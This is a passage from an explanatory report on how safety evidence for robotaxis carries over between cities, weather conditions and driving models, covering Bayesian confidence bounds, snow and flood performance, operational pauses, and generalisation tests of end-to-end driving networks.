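| Both cities meet the goal | ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 | 70% |
| Both are just above the human rate | p | p | 1 − θ | 10% |
| A is almost perfect, B is just above the human rate | b | p | 1 − φ | 20% |

Here *b* is the best rate that vehicle technology allows, which they set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles because a tire or engine can always fail. After *n*_A miles in City A and *n*_B in City B, each possibility keeps a weight equal to its prior probability times the chance that it would have produced no deaths:

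**G = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)**

**H = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(n_A + n_B)**

**D = (1 − φ) × (1 − b)^(n_A) × (1 − p)^(n_B)**

**confidence that B is as safe as human drivers = G / (G + H + D)**

If φ + θ is 1 or less, the guaranteed confidence is zero regardless of the driving.

Suppose City A has had 69 million miles without a death and φ is 80%. *G* has barely changed, at 0.695. *H* has halved to 0.047, but *D* is still 0.2, because an almost perfect City A would have produced the same record. The guaranteed confidence in City B is therefore only 74%. To reach 95%, driving in City B has to shrink the ratio of *H* + *D* to *G* by a factor of almost seven. Halving that ratio takes about 64 million miles, so the total for City B is 177 million miles. Zhao and colleagues give this as around 170 million.

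The paper once describes this result as a claim that the system is "100 times safer than humans", but the calculation is for parity with human drivers. The hundredfold figure is the engineering goal. No amount of driving could raise confidence that the system meets this goal to 95%, because the worst prior would put the remaining 10% of probability on a rate so close to the goal that the fleet's driving could never distinguish the two.

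City B needs 177 million miles, while City A needed only 69 million, so an assessor might prefer to discard the City A record and start again. Zhao and colleagues reply that the City A assessment started from a direct 90% belief that the goal was met, while the City B assessment has only the weaker belief that City B is probably no worse than City A.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) covers the case where the assessor also has 90% confidence that the system meets the goal in City B. The table applies both versions of the theorem to 69 million miles driven without a death in City A.

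| Belief that B is no worse | Miles needed in B, belief in the goal for A only | Miles needed in B, belief in the goal for both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 11 million |
| 95% | 72 million | 47 million |
| 90% | 117 million | 81 million |
| 80% | 177 million | 81 million |

The last column allows a fair comparison, because an assessor who held that direct belief about City B and ignored City A would need 69 million miles. Compared with that figure, the no-worse-than belief saves 58 million miles at 99%, 22 million at 95%, and nothing below about 92%.

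All of these figures apply only if neither city has had a crash of the kind being counted. Waymo has had three serious-injury crashes, so an analyst could not apply the theorem to those or to injury crashes in general.

### When more success in City A counts against City B

Doubt about whether the cities are alike limits what driving in City A can establish about City B. Without any driving in City B, the confidence guaranteed by the first version of the theorem cannot exceed (φ + θ − 1) / θ. For θ = 90% and φ = 80%, this limit is 78%. Even with the best possible City A record, City B would need 161 million miles.

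That best record is about 360 million miles long. Beyond it, every 99 death-free miles in City A add about one mile to what City B needs. After 10 billion miles in City A, City B would need 258 million. *G* begins to shrink because so many miles without a death would be slightly surprising even for a system that only just meets the goal. *D* stays the same because they would not be surprising if City A were almost perfect. The evidence therefore increasingly favors the possibility that City A is almost perfect and City B is not.

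With 99% confidence that City B is no worse, no new driving is required there if City A has between about 93 million and 14 billion miles. Waymo's entire fleet has driven 271 million miles, so the reversal has little practical importance at these death rates. The cap matters much more because it applies from the start.

### Sound caution or an artifact?

The reversal has a sensible basis, because "City B is no worse than City A" is a much stronger claim if City A turns out to have almost no deaths than if its death rate is ordinary. An assessor who formed the belief while expecting an ordinary rate should reconsider it after seeing almost no deaths, since that result may only mean that City A is unusually easy to drive in.

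The size of the penalty is harder to defend. The worst prior puts the entire 20% doubt about similarity on the possibility that the death rate in City B is barely above the human rate, which is the hardest failure to detect and also the least harmful. If that doubt were instead about a death rate ten times the human rate, 35 million miles in City B would be enough, rather than 177 million.

In the second version of the theorem, safe driving in City A can lower the guaranteed confidence in City B. With 90% confidence in the goal for each city and a 95% no-worse-than belief, the worst prior assigns a 5% chance that the cars have a fatal crash on every mile in City A but are very safe in City B. One uneventful mile in City A rules this out, and the guaranteed confidence in City B falls from 90% to 89.5%. No sensible assessor would hold such a prior, but it also explains why, at 90% or 80% in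 the table, using City A's perfect record requires 12 million more miles than ignoring it.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, acknowledge that these priors don't represent what the assessor believes. They call the conservatism "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior depends on the claim, the data and the beliefs the assessor has stated. For example, the prior that is worst for confidence in a bound isn't the worst for the expected death rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other produces optimistic answers. As the assessor states more beliefs, the result approaches ordinary Bayesian inference, so an absurd worst case is a sign that the assessor has left out something they know.

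In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) add the belief that City B is no worse than City A with probability φ, whatever City A's true rate is. They call this unconditional improvement. Both odd effects then disappear, and confidence in City B rises steadily with driving in City A toward a limit of φ. In that limit, φ has the same effect as a direct belief that City B meets the goal, so a φ of 90% leaves 69 million miles to drive and a φ of 95% leaves none. They proved this only for an unlimited City A record.

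The stronger belief needs stronger evidence than a good reputation in other places, which doesn't show how City B compares with an exceptionally safe City A. Salako and colleagues describe a case that would justify it, in which the test environment has the same kinds of situations as the real one but the difficult kinds come up more often. If the system is as likely to fail in a given kind of situation in one place as in the other, the real environment has to be safer, however safe the test environment proves to be. For cities, that condition is the assumption that conditional rates carry over, and φ is the confidence in it.

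CBI is also extremely sensitive to failures. If one person dies during the driving in a single city, Zhao and colleagues' formula raises the requirement for parity from 69 million death-free miles to about 1.6 billion miles in total. The worst prior then has its 90% probability at one death in 10¹⁵ miles instead of at the engineering goal, and a death would be nearly impossible at that rate. A regulator may want a severe response to a death, but the severity here depends mainly on a guess about the best rate that technology could ever achieve.

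### From winter to summer, and back

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the approach in August 2026 to their seasonal example, in which the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. The claim is a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 scenarios. Their assessor is 80% confident that the system meets a goal of one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report 84.4% confidence in the claim without any winter record and 89.9% after 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They count those 1,000 winter scenarios as about 120 summer scenarios, and further winter scenarios add less and less confidence.

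These figures are approximate. The short paper omits its proof, and its stated beliefs give 82.7% rather than 84.4% for the summer scenarios alone. When the winter record is added, the formula from Salako and colleagues gives 84.7% rather than 89.9% for the same beliefs. By that formula, the winter record replaces about 160 summer scenarios, and no winter record could replace more than about 260. With either set of figures, a source scenario is worth much less than a target one, even though the system and the streets are the same.

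The example also moves from winter to the easier conditions of summer. For a move from summer to winter, the same weather statistics would be evidence that the target is worse, and an assessor might have only 10% confidence that winter is no worse than summer. Without a direct belief about winter, the original theorem would then guarantee no confidence at all, because φ + θ would be less than 1. Operators often move to harder conditions, as Waymo did when it went from Chandler to San Francisco.

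If the failure rate in adverse scenarios and the rate in all others stay the same, winter's overall rate is at most 14 / 9, or 1.56, times summer's. The assessor could still use some of the summer evidence by stating that bound as the belief. They would multiply the summer rate by 1.56 before applying the theorem, so 1,000 summer scenarios would count as about 640, and the goal they support would be 1.56 times looser. This works only if the ratio is modest and the source includes every condition found in the target.

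### Tracking each driving condition separately

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2025), Peter Popov, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, objects to using one overall accident rate. He proposes a model that separately estimates the accident rate in each driving condition and how often each condition occurs. Every accident-free mile lowers the estimated rate for the condition it was driven in, but it also changes the estimates of those frequencies.

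In an invented example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. Much of that driving is in a condition that was expected to be rare and is also the riskiest:

| Condition | Expected share before | Expected share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles before | Accidents per 1,000 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
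| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Overall | | | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The rate falls in every condition, but the overall rate rises. Popov's confidence that the overall rate is at most 2 per 1,000 miles drops from 41% to 36%. Under a model with a single rate, accident-free driving can only increase confidence. Popov reports 54% for CBI and concludes that CBI isn't always conservative.

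That comparison is unfair to CBI. It assumes 41% confidence in a rate of at most 1 per 1,000 miles, but Popov's own prior gives that less than 3% and reaches 41% only at 2 per 1,000. Using both figures correctly gives CBI a confidence of 42%. This is still higher than 36%, so Popov is right that a single rate can hide a shift toward harder driving. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) describes the difference as small when there are no accidents. Popov's other complaint, that CBI overreacts to accidents, is stronger. After two accidents in the 500 miles, CBI's confidence falls to about 3 in 100,000, compared with 34% in Popov's model.

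The pessimism in Popov's example is open to question because the model treats test miles as a sample of future driving. If the operator had sent its cars into condition 1 to learn more about it, the future mix of conditions wouldn't have changed, and the estimated overall rate would have fallen to 1.95. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) uses the whole fleet's record to estimate the rate in each condition, and each car's own driving to estimate that car's mix.

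The same division would suit a new city, and amounts to reweighting that includes the uncertainty in both the rates and the mix. If the conditional rates carry over, the operator needs extra miles only in conditions that are common in the new city and poorly tested elsewhere. Popov treats the conditions as independent, so a million miles in light rain would not change the estimate for heavy rain. Popov looked for real accident data to demonstrate the method and found none with enough detail in the American, British or German databases.

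### Starting with a weaker claim

An operator can start carrying passengers before it has proved a long-run death rate. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) seek "more moderate, but useful, confidence" that can grow as a fleet drives safely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this kind of staged deployment, using CBI to set a lower limit on the chance of completing a fixed amount of future driving without a failure.

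Salako and Muhammad's formula shows how much easier this is. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the system meets the hundredfold goal in the new city. If a distance is short enough that a system meeting the goal would almost certainly have no deaths, then a system that has driven it once without a death has at least a 97% chance of doing so again. Human drivers have a 97% chance of driving about 2.5 million miles without a death. So after 2.5 million death-free miles, the system would be at least as likely as human drivers to complete the next 2.5 million without one. Waymo drove that far in Austin about every two months in late 2025.

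This claim is much weaker than a claim that the system matches human drivers in the long run. In the worst case on which it is based, there is still a 5% chance that the system's death rate in the new city is about 27 times the human rate.

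## Does evidence from dry roads say anything about snow, heavy rain and fog?

A fleet that has driven only on dry roads has no crash rate for snow, and no statistical method can calculate one from its record alone. Some engineering evidence transfers, because ice on a test track in Michigan is about as slippery as ice in Denver. Operators mostly park their cars in the worst weather, which protects riders but leaves the crash record with little data from storms.

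### What weather does to the sensors

Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Fog weakens each pulse on the way to an object and again on the way back. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which fog removes 95% of the light in a beam. If visibility is 100 meters, an object 50 meters away returns about 5% as much light as it would in clear air, and an object 100 meters away returns about 0.25%.

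Snowflakes and raindrops also reflect some of the pulses, so the lidar records points in empty air. The software has to discard those points and keep the ones from real objects. The car brakes for snowflakes if the software discards too few points, and may react late to a pedestrian if it discards too many. Radar uses much longer waves, which pass through fog almost unaffected, but it shows objects in less detail.

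Waymo (2022) lists two further problems: reflections from wet roads that confuse cameras, and droplets, dirt or ice on the sensors. Jalopnik's *Chasing Winter Storms Will Be A Frigid Nightmare For Waymo* cites a study in which ice on a lidar lens cut the data through it by up to 99%. Waymo's newest cars have heating elements and automated cleaning to prevent this, so the relevant number for them is how often the cleaning fails, which the company hasn't published.

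Snow also hides lane markings. A car with lidar can still locate itself by matching its surroundings to a stored map, as a specialist explains in MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025), but lidar works less well while snow is falling. Frances Zhu of the Colorado School of Mines says in Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* that partly plowed roads hide the curb edges and other cues that human drivers use, and that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors".

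The effects of snow, heavy rain and fog depend on the vehicle's equipment. Tesla and Waymo are both bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area, and Tesla relies on cameras alone, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). A safe winter for one company would be weak evidence about the other's safety, even on the same streets.

### Grip and stopping distance

Friction limits how hard any car can brake. If *v* is the speed, μ the friction between tires and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), then

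**braking distance = v² / (2 × μ × g)**

At 30 miles an hour (13.4 meters per second), the calculated braking distance is about 11 meters on dry asphalt and 46 meters on packed snow. The last column of the table gives the highest speed at which a car could stop within 50 meters, assuming it takes half a second to start braking.

| Surface | Typical friction | Braking distance from 30 mph | Highest speed for stopping within 50 m |
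|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 11 m | 54 mph |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 18 m | 44 mph |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 46 m | 29 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 92 m | 21 mph |

If a car braking from 30 miles an hour on dry asphalt could just stop in time for a pedestrian, the same car on packed snow would still be going 26 miles an hour when it reached them. From 15 miles an hour, it would stop in time on the snow, because packed snow provides a quarter of the friction and halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

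A robotaxi can't control the speed of the car behind it. Being hit from behind probably accounts for a large share of the injury crashes in Waymo's record, and a following driver needs four times the distance to stop on snow as on a dry road. Waymo's injury rate has been steady from city to city, but it may not stay the same on snow, even if Waymo's own driving is faultless.

### How much more often people crash in bad weather

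Waymo (2019) cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that weather contributes to 21% of the country's crashes. To work out how much the crash rate rises in bad weather, we would also need the share of miles driven in it. If that share were 10%, the crash rate would be about 2.4 times as high as in good weather, but if it were 21%, the rates would be equal.

In *Effects of Adverse Weather on Traffic Crashes*, Qiu and Nixon (2008) combined earlier studies that did compare rates. They found that snow raised the crash rate by 84% and the injury rate by 75%, and that rain raised them by 71% and 49%. Injuries rose less than crashes in both cases, so the average crash was somewhat milder.

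*Effects of Snowfalls on Motor Vehicle Collisions, Injuries, and Fatalities* (Eisenberg and Warner, 2005) compared snowy days with dry days in the United States. Snowy days had 45% more crashes with only property damage and 23% more with nonfatal injuries, but 7% fewer fatal crashes. Slower driving probably explains much of this pattern. The figures are counts per day, and people drive less when it snows, so the risk per mile was higher than they suggest. The first snowy day of the year had 14% more fatal crashes than other snowy days, perhaps because drivers were out of practice.

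Safety could therefore carry over to snow for deaths but not for minor crashes. The reverse could also be true for an automated system that failed to notice ice and kept its normal speed, because it would lose the protection that people get from slowing down.

### Why the dry record can't be reweighted to include snow

Reweighting needs a crash rate for every condition in the new city. For a fleet that has never driven on snow, the snow rate is zero crashes divided by zero miles, which is undefined. A Bayesian model will still produce a snow rate, but that rate comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions.

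The 1.75 multiplier for human drivers on snow may not apply to Waymo's system, because it reflects how well people see, how much they slow down and which of them stay at home. These factors don't determine how well a lidar filter works or how often ice covers a sensor. Multiplying Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by 1.75 would give about 1.2 on snow, but the system's true multiplier could be lower than 1.75 or many times higher.

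A city's overall crash rate is a poor measure of how safely the system drives on snow. Suppose snow covers the road on 3% of a city's miles, the system keeps its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on the rest, and the human benchmark is 3.25, as in Austin. The system's overall rate would stay below the benchmark until its rate on snow reached about 87, roughly 15 times the rate human drivers would have on snow. An operator could therefore truthfully report that its cars were safer than human drivers over the whole year, even though passengers during a snowstorm would have been much safer with a human driver.

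### What snow miles cost

With the same benchmark of 3.25, the zero-event formula requires about 0.92 million miles without an injury crash. If those have to be snow miles, and snow covers 3% of the fleet's driving, the fleet needs

**0.92 million / 0.03 ≈ 31 million miles in all**

Waymo opened in Denver with "dozens" of cars, according to Prentzel (2026). Fifty cars each driving 200 miles a day would take more than eight years to cover 31 million miles.

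| What the snow miles have to show | Snow miles without such a crash | Total miles if 3% are on snow |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than people have on snow (5.7 per million miles) | 0.53 million | 18 million |
| Fewer injury crashes than people have in all weather (3.25) | 0.92 million | 31 million |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes than people have in all weather (0.17) | 18 million | 590 million |

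The distance in the first row is the easiest to reach because human drivers do worse on snow, so the system has a weaker record to beat. The distance in the last row is more than twice what Waymo's whole fleet had driven by June 2026.

Even these totals are for snow as a single condition, but Waymo describes snow as a spectrum from a light dusting to a whiteout, with icy patches and snowbanks that vary independently. If a tenth of the snow miles were on ice, collecting 0.92 million miles on ice would take about 310 million miles of ordinary service.

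An operator can gather this evidence in fewer miles by driving where snow is more common. In a place where 30% of winter miles are snowy, about 3 million miles would provide the same evidence as 31 million where 3% are. The operator could also combine snow miles from several cities, which is reasonable to the extent that snow is equally dangerous in all of them. Both approaches still rely on evidence transferring between places, but applying evidence from snow in Michigan to snow in Denver requires a much smaller assumption than applying evidence from dry roads in Phoenix.

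### Which tests carry over

In October 2025, Waymo described a winter program that combines driving in snow with closed-course tests, simulation and rules for when its cars may operate. Each of these supports a different part of the safety argument.

Component tests transfer best to a new area because they measure physical quantities. An engineer can spray a sensor with freezing water in a chamber and record how far away it still detects a pedestrian. That distance will be about the same in any city with the same weather. Waymo's latest system has new radar algorithms for tracking objects in rain and snow, and lidar redesigned to work better through bad weather, according to Westword. Engineers can verify such improvements in a chamber without driving on public roads.

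**Closed-course tests** show how the car behaves when it loses grip. Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Engineers can set a safe speed using the measured friction and detection distance. If the sensors reliably detect a pedestrian at 50 meters in falling snow and the road is covered in packed snow, the table above gives a limit of 29 miles an hour.

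The car can choose a safe speed only if it knows the friction before it brakes. If it drives at 29 miles an hour because it expects packed snow, but the road is icy, it will still be moving at about 21 when it reaches the pedestrian. A track test measures how the car handles ice that engineers put there, but not how often it will misjudge ice in Denver.

Simulation can repeat a rare event thousands of times. Waymo uses it to prepare for events such as the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. Checking the simulator's accuracy requires driving in real snow, but a fleet can record hundreds of near misses in one winter to compare with the simulation.

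**Supervised winter driving** is the only one of the four that includes other people's behavior. Drivers follow the tire tracks of the car ahead instead of the painted lanes, and pedestrians walk in the road when sidewalks are buried. After the winter of 2025–26, Waymo told PhillyVoice that it was learning "how each city responds to snow", including changes to road maintenance, closures and public transit. It was also working on where to pick up riders when snowbanks line the curb. These details are local, so a company can't learn how Denver plows its side streets by driving in Buffalo.

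Supervised driving can't be used to measure how often the system would crash on its own, because the specialist prevents some of the crashes. The number of takeovers per thousand miles driven in snow would be a useful substitute, but Waymo's winter announcements don't include it.

### Denver's missing winter

Waymo arrived in Denver in September 2025 expecting to practice in snow, but the city then had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, Westword reported. About a dozen cars drove there, and Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026) says humans were still in the driver's seats.

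Waymo answered that experience with snow elsewhere would be enough. Its spokesperson Sandy Karp told Westword that "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet", whether it drives through snowstorms in Minneapolis or record cold in Florida. In March 2026, Waymo released videos of its cars in snow in Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington.

Karp's point is sound as a description of training, because every car gets the same software update. It is weaker as an argument about safety, because someone still has to measure how well a skill learned in Minneapolis works in Denver. The videos show that the cars can drive in snow, but not how often they fail, since the company chose which trips to release. In Philadelphia, the car was on a freshly plowed street with a light dusting of snow.

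The public service opened on September 1, 2026, before the first winter storms. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) says the company spent months validating its performance on local streets, but doesn't mention snow.

TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city with a Waymo service. It also reports that Waymo did not say whether its Denver cars would drive in snow. A Waymo spokesperson had earlier told Smart Cities Dive that, in the immediate future, the company would "pause operations if weather conditions are outside of the scope of our technology". Neither article gives the amount of snow that would lead to a pause. As of early December 2026, public reports do not establish whether Denver's driverless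 service runs during snowfall.

Other cold cities are further behind. Waymo began driving in Minneapolis in November 2025 and said it was still validating its newest system for snow and ice there (Waymo, 2025). The company told the Star Tribune that it hoped to serve Minnesotans all year, but acknowledged that no driver should be on the road in some conditions. Waymo also plans a service in Toronto. Experts interviewed by Hughes (2026) think snow is a solvable problem, but one that will take more data and time.

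According to TNW, European Union rules make an automated system's ODD, including environmental limits such as weather, part of what regulators approve. A vehicle that reaches one of those limits must bring itself to a safe state. Waymo planned to begin mapping Munich in the fall of 2026 for a service in late 2027, but no approval yet covers winter driving in Bavaria. Europe's first commercial robotaxi service runs in Zagreb, where it snows, but TNW gives no winter results from it.

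The European approach has the advantage that a developer seeking approval for "snow up to 5 centimeters deep" has to state that limit in advance, so a regulator can ask for tests at exactly that depth. In Denver, Waymo can change its snow limit from one storm to the next without telling anyone.

### Floods as a test of pausing

Waymo's experience with heavy rain is the best public evidence on whether an operator can keep its cars out of weather they can't handle. Its California filing lists all rain as part of the ODD, but the company has repeatedly stopped service because of flooding, in several cases after a car had driven into the water.

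On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles. The same day, as an interim measure, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when those roads were likely to flood.

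A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. By May 25, service was suspended in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The interim restriction had not kept the fleet out of floodwater, although the Atlanta road may not have been one of the faster roads it covered.

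San Francisco has had both kinds of pause. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo stopped there on Christmas Day 2025 after a flash flood warning. Waymo paused service there twice in November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the first pause came after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The second came before the storms arrived.

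Pausing on a forecast is safer than pausing after a car gets stuck, but it interrupts service more often, because many forecast storms turn out to be mild. Snow makes the choice harder because it can start in the middle of a trip, and then every car in the city has to find somewhere to stop at about the same time. TNW reports that Waymo has compared its plan for deteriorating weather to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. That works well for one motorcyclist, but dozens of cars parked along unplowed streets could block a snowplow or an ambulance, and other drivers could slide into them.

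### A clean record with no storms in it

Pausing service during storms can make a system that drives badly in them look the same as one that drives well. Suppose a fleet would drive 10 million miles a year, 3% of them in storms, and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in other weather. If its rate in storms is 20 per million, its overall rate without pausing would be 1.25. If it pauses for all but 10,000 of its storm miles, its overall rate falls to 0.69. A system that was excellent in storms would have a rate of 0.67 under the same policy, and the difference would be too small to detect. Looking only at the 10,000 storm miles wouldn't help either, because the bad system would have an 82% chance of completing them without an injury crash.

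The pauses also make the comparison with human drivers slightly unfair, since the human benchmark includes people who drove through the storms, but fair weather explains little of Waymo's advantage. Even if Waymo had stopped whenever it rained, and analysts removed the 21% of human crashes to which weather contributed while keeping all the human miles, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would only shrink to about 77%. This estimate is rough because it applies a national share of all crashes to injury crashes in five mostly mild areas.

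Pausing service is usually the right decision for riders. But some of them will make the trip anyway with a human driver, so some of the crashes the fleet avoids may happen in those cars instead. Whether pausing makes a city safer overall depends on how many people stay home.

An operator can protect riders and still learn about storms by suspending public service and continuing to drive with specialists at the wheel, as long as the streets are passable and the authorities haven't asked people to stay off them. If it published its snow miles, takeovers and hours of suspended service for each city, outsiders could judge how much of the winter its safety record covers. Waymo doesn't publish its miles by weather, so a count of its crashes in snow wouldn't be enough to calculate a crash rate.

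## Do driving models trained on many places remove the need to test each city?

Developers can try to fill gaps such as missing snow miles by training a single model on driving from dozens of countries, so that few cities contain anything new. This probably helps the model drive in unfamiliar places. Local testing is still necessary, because no developer has published failure rates from enough cities to show how often such a model would be unsafe in the next one.

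### One network instead of maps and rules

Many driving systems use separate programs to detect other road users, predict their movements and plan the car's path. In end-to-end driving, a single neural network plans the path directly from the sensor data. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *RoCA* that engineers can then improve all the parts together instead of developing each one alone. The British company Wayve uses this approach. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes a network that has to process tens of millions of numbers from its sensors ten times a second.

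Older systems often also rely on a detailed map, according to a University of Cambridge article on Wayve, so a company has to survey a city before its cars can drive there. Waymo's cars use such maps and Wayve's do not.

Safety evidence transfers more easily when a system drives without maps, because it runs the same software everywhere and a good record in Phoenix is no evidence about errors in a map of Denver. But a single end-to-end network may be harder to test in parts. When the detector is a separate program, engineers can measure how far away it finds a pedestrian in fog and reuse the result in any foggy city. An end-to-end network may not output detections at all, although many research models still do.

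### What the companies claim

Wayve makes the boldest claims. In a funding announcement, Wayve (2026) said that during 2025 it had driven "zero-shot", meaning without first fine-tuning its model for the city, in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. The underlying model had learned from driving in over 70 countries but had no local data for 219 of the cities. Wayve's earlier post, *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), describes "a single, intelligent model that can drive anywhere".

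Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027. Customers live in far more places than any robotaxi fleet serves, so unless Tesla restricts the feature by area, it will operate in many towns where driverless cars have no track record. Nvidia's investment in Wayve shows confidence in the approach but is not evidence that it is safe.

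Waymo also calls its technology highly transferable, but it still compares its driving in each new city with a baseline before carrying passengers.

These are mostly claims about skill. To argue that local testing is unnecessary, a company would also have to claim that a model trained in enough places will perform in a new city about as it has in earlier ones, so its average crash rate so far applies there too. Training in many places could plausibly have this effect. A model that has seen only Singapore can't tell that keeping left is a local rule, but one that has also seen Boston can learn that the side of the road varies.

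Even if training on many places works, a model may drive well in a new city before anyone can show that it does. It could drive excellently in Denver on its first morning of service, but there would be no local driving data from which to estimate its crash rate. An operator that skipped local testing would need evidence from other cities strong enough to make up for the missing Denver data.

### Tests in cities left out of training

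The most detailed recent experiment took place entirely in simulation. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, used 3,200 recorded traffic scenarios, each nine seconds long, to train a model to imitate Boston drivers. They then tested it in Singapore scenarios, counting each run as a success if the model reached its goal in time. The model received the positions of lanes and nearby vehicles instead of camera images, so the experiment tested its driving decisions but not its vision.

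Next, copies of the model trained together in a simulator on Singapore's road maps, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. The simulator rewarded them for reaching their goals and penalized them for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty kept them close to the humanlike driving they had learned in Boston.

| Model tested in Singapore | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitates Boston drivers | 42% |
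| Imitates Singapore drivers | 55% |
| Boston model after practice on Singapore maps | 87% to 94% |
| Recorded human driving, replayed through the simulator's controls | 88% |

The model trained on Singapore drivers still failed 45% of the time, so moving from Boston accounts for only about 13 points of the Boston model's 58% failure rate. Most of the rest probably comes from too little data, which is how Wang and colleagues explain the Singapore model's modest score.

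Practice on Singapore's maps reduced off-road failures from 36.0% of attempts to 0.9%, and collision failures from 3.9% to 0.7%. The same amount of practice on Boston scenarios helped much less in Singapore. A model trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and hit another car head-on.

These failure rates are far higher than those of deployed cars. At 20 miles an hour, a car covers 0.05 miles in nine seconds, so a collision in 0.7% of attempts would mean one about every 7 miles. In Jang's study, Waymo's cars had one federally reportable crash about every 180,000 miles. Wang and colleagues present their method as an efficient way to adapt a model, and say the results don't show that it is ready for the road.

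Adaptation also produces a new version of the model, so the old version's crash record in Boston would not apply to the one trained on Singapore's maps. A company that uses one unmodified model everywhere, as Wayve says it does, avoids this problem.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, on recorded drives. The model was trained only on data from Boston and then planned paths in three areas of Singapore. The table gives the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's, and the share of planned paths that would have led to a collision. The last column shows the results when the model adjusted itself during the test.

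| Area | Distance from human path | Collisions | Collisions with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The collision rate was 10 to 51 times as high in Singapore as in Boston, though the exact multiples mean little because the Boston rate is so close to zero. Within Singapore, One-North had more than four times the collision rate of Queenstown despite almost the same path error, so a model can stay equally close to human driving in two places and still be much less safe in one of them. Even the Boston rate is far above that of deployed vehicles, at one collision in about 170 miles if each planned path covers three seconds at 20 miles an hour.

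*CityGen* (2026) also reports that differences in appearance, road layout and traffic often cause severe performance losses in new cities, and it reduces these losses by generating training images in the style of the target city. A method by Yasarla and colleagues compares each new scene with a stored set of typical scenes, and its confidence falls as the resemblance weakens. An operator could use this confidence measure to choose where to test first in a new city, but a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

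Most of these experiments train on only one or two cities, so they don't show what training on dozens can achieve. Wayve's own results come closer to showing this. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the company's model lagged when it first drove in the United States without American training data. Its performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of local data, and 40-fold after another 400. *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports that the 500 hours brought the model close to its level in Britain.

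If the 40-fold gain is measured from the first American drives, the model initially performed about a fortieth as well in America as in Britain. James also reports that early results in Germany, after work in several countries, were three times as good as the first American ones. This supports training on varied places, but on the same scale Germany would still be below a tenth of the British level. The comparison is rough because neither article defines performance. The model has also learned from many more countries since then.

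### Each city as one trial

Many cities could support a claim about the next one if a company treated each city as a single trial. Suppose it draws *n* cities at random and its model passes a safety test in all of them. If a share *f* of all cities would fail the model, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The zero-event rule, applied to cities instead of miles, then gives

**f ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n**

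| Random cities, all passed | Largest share of cities that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
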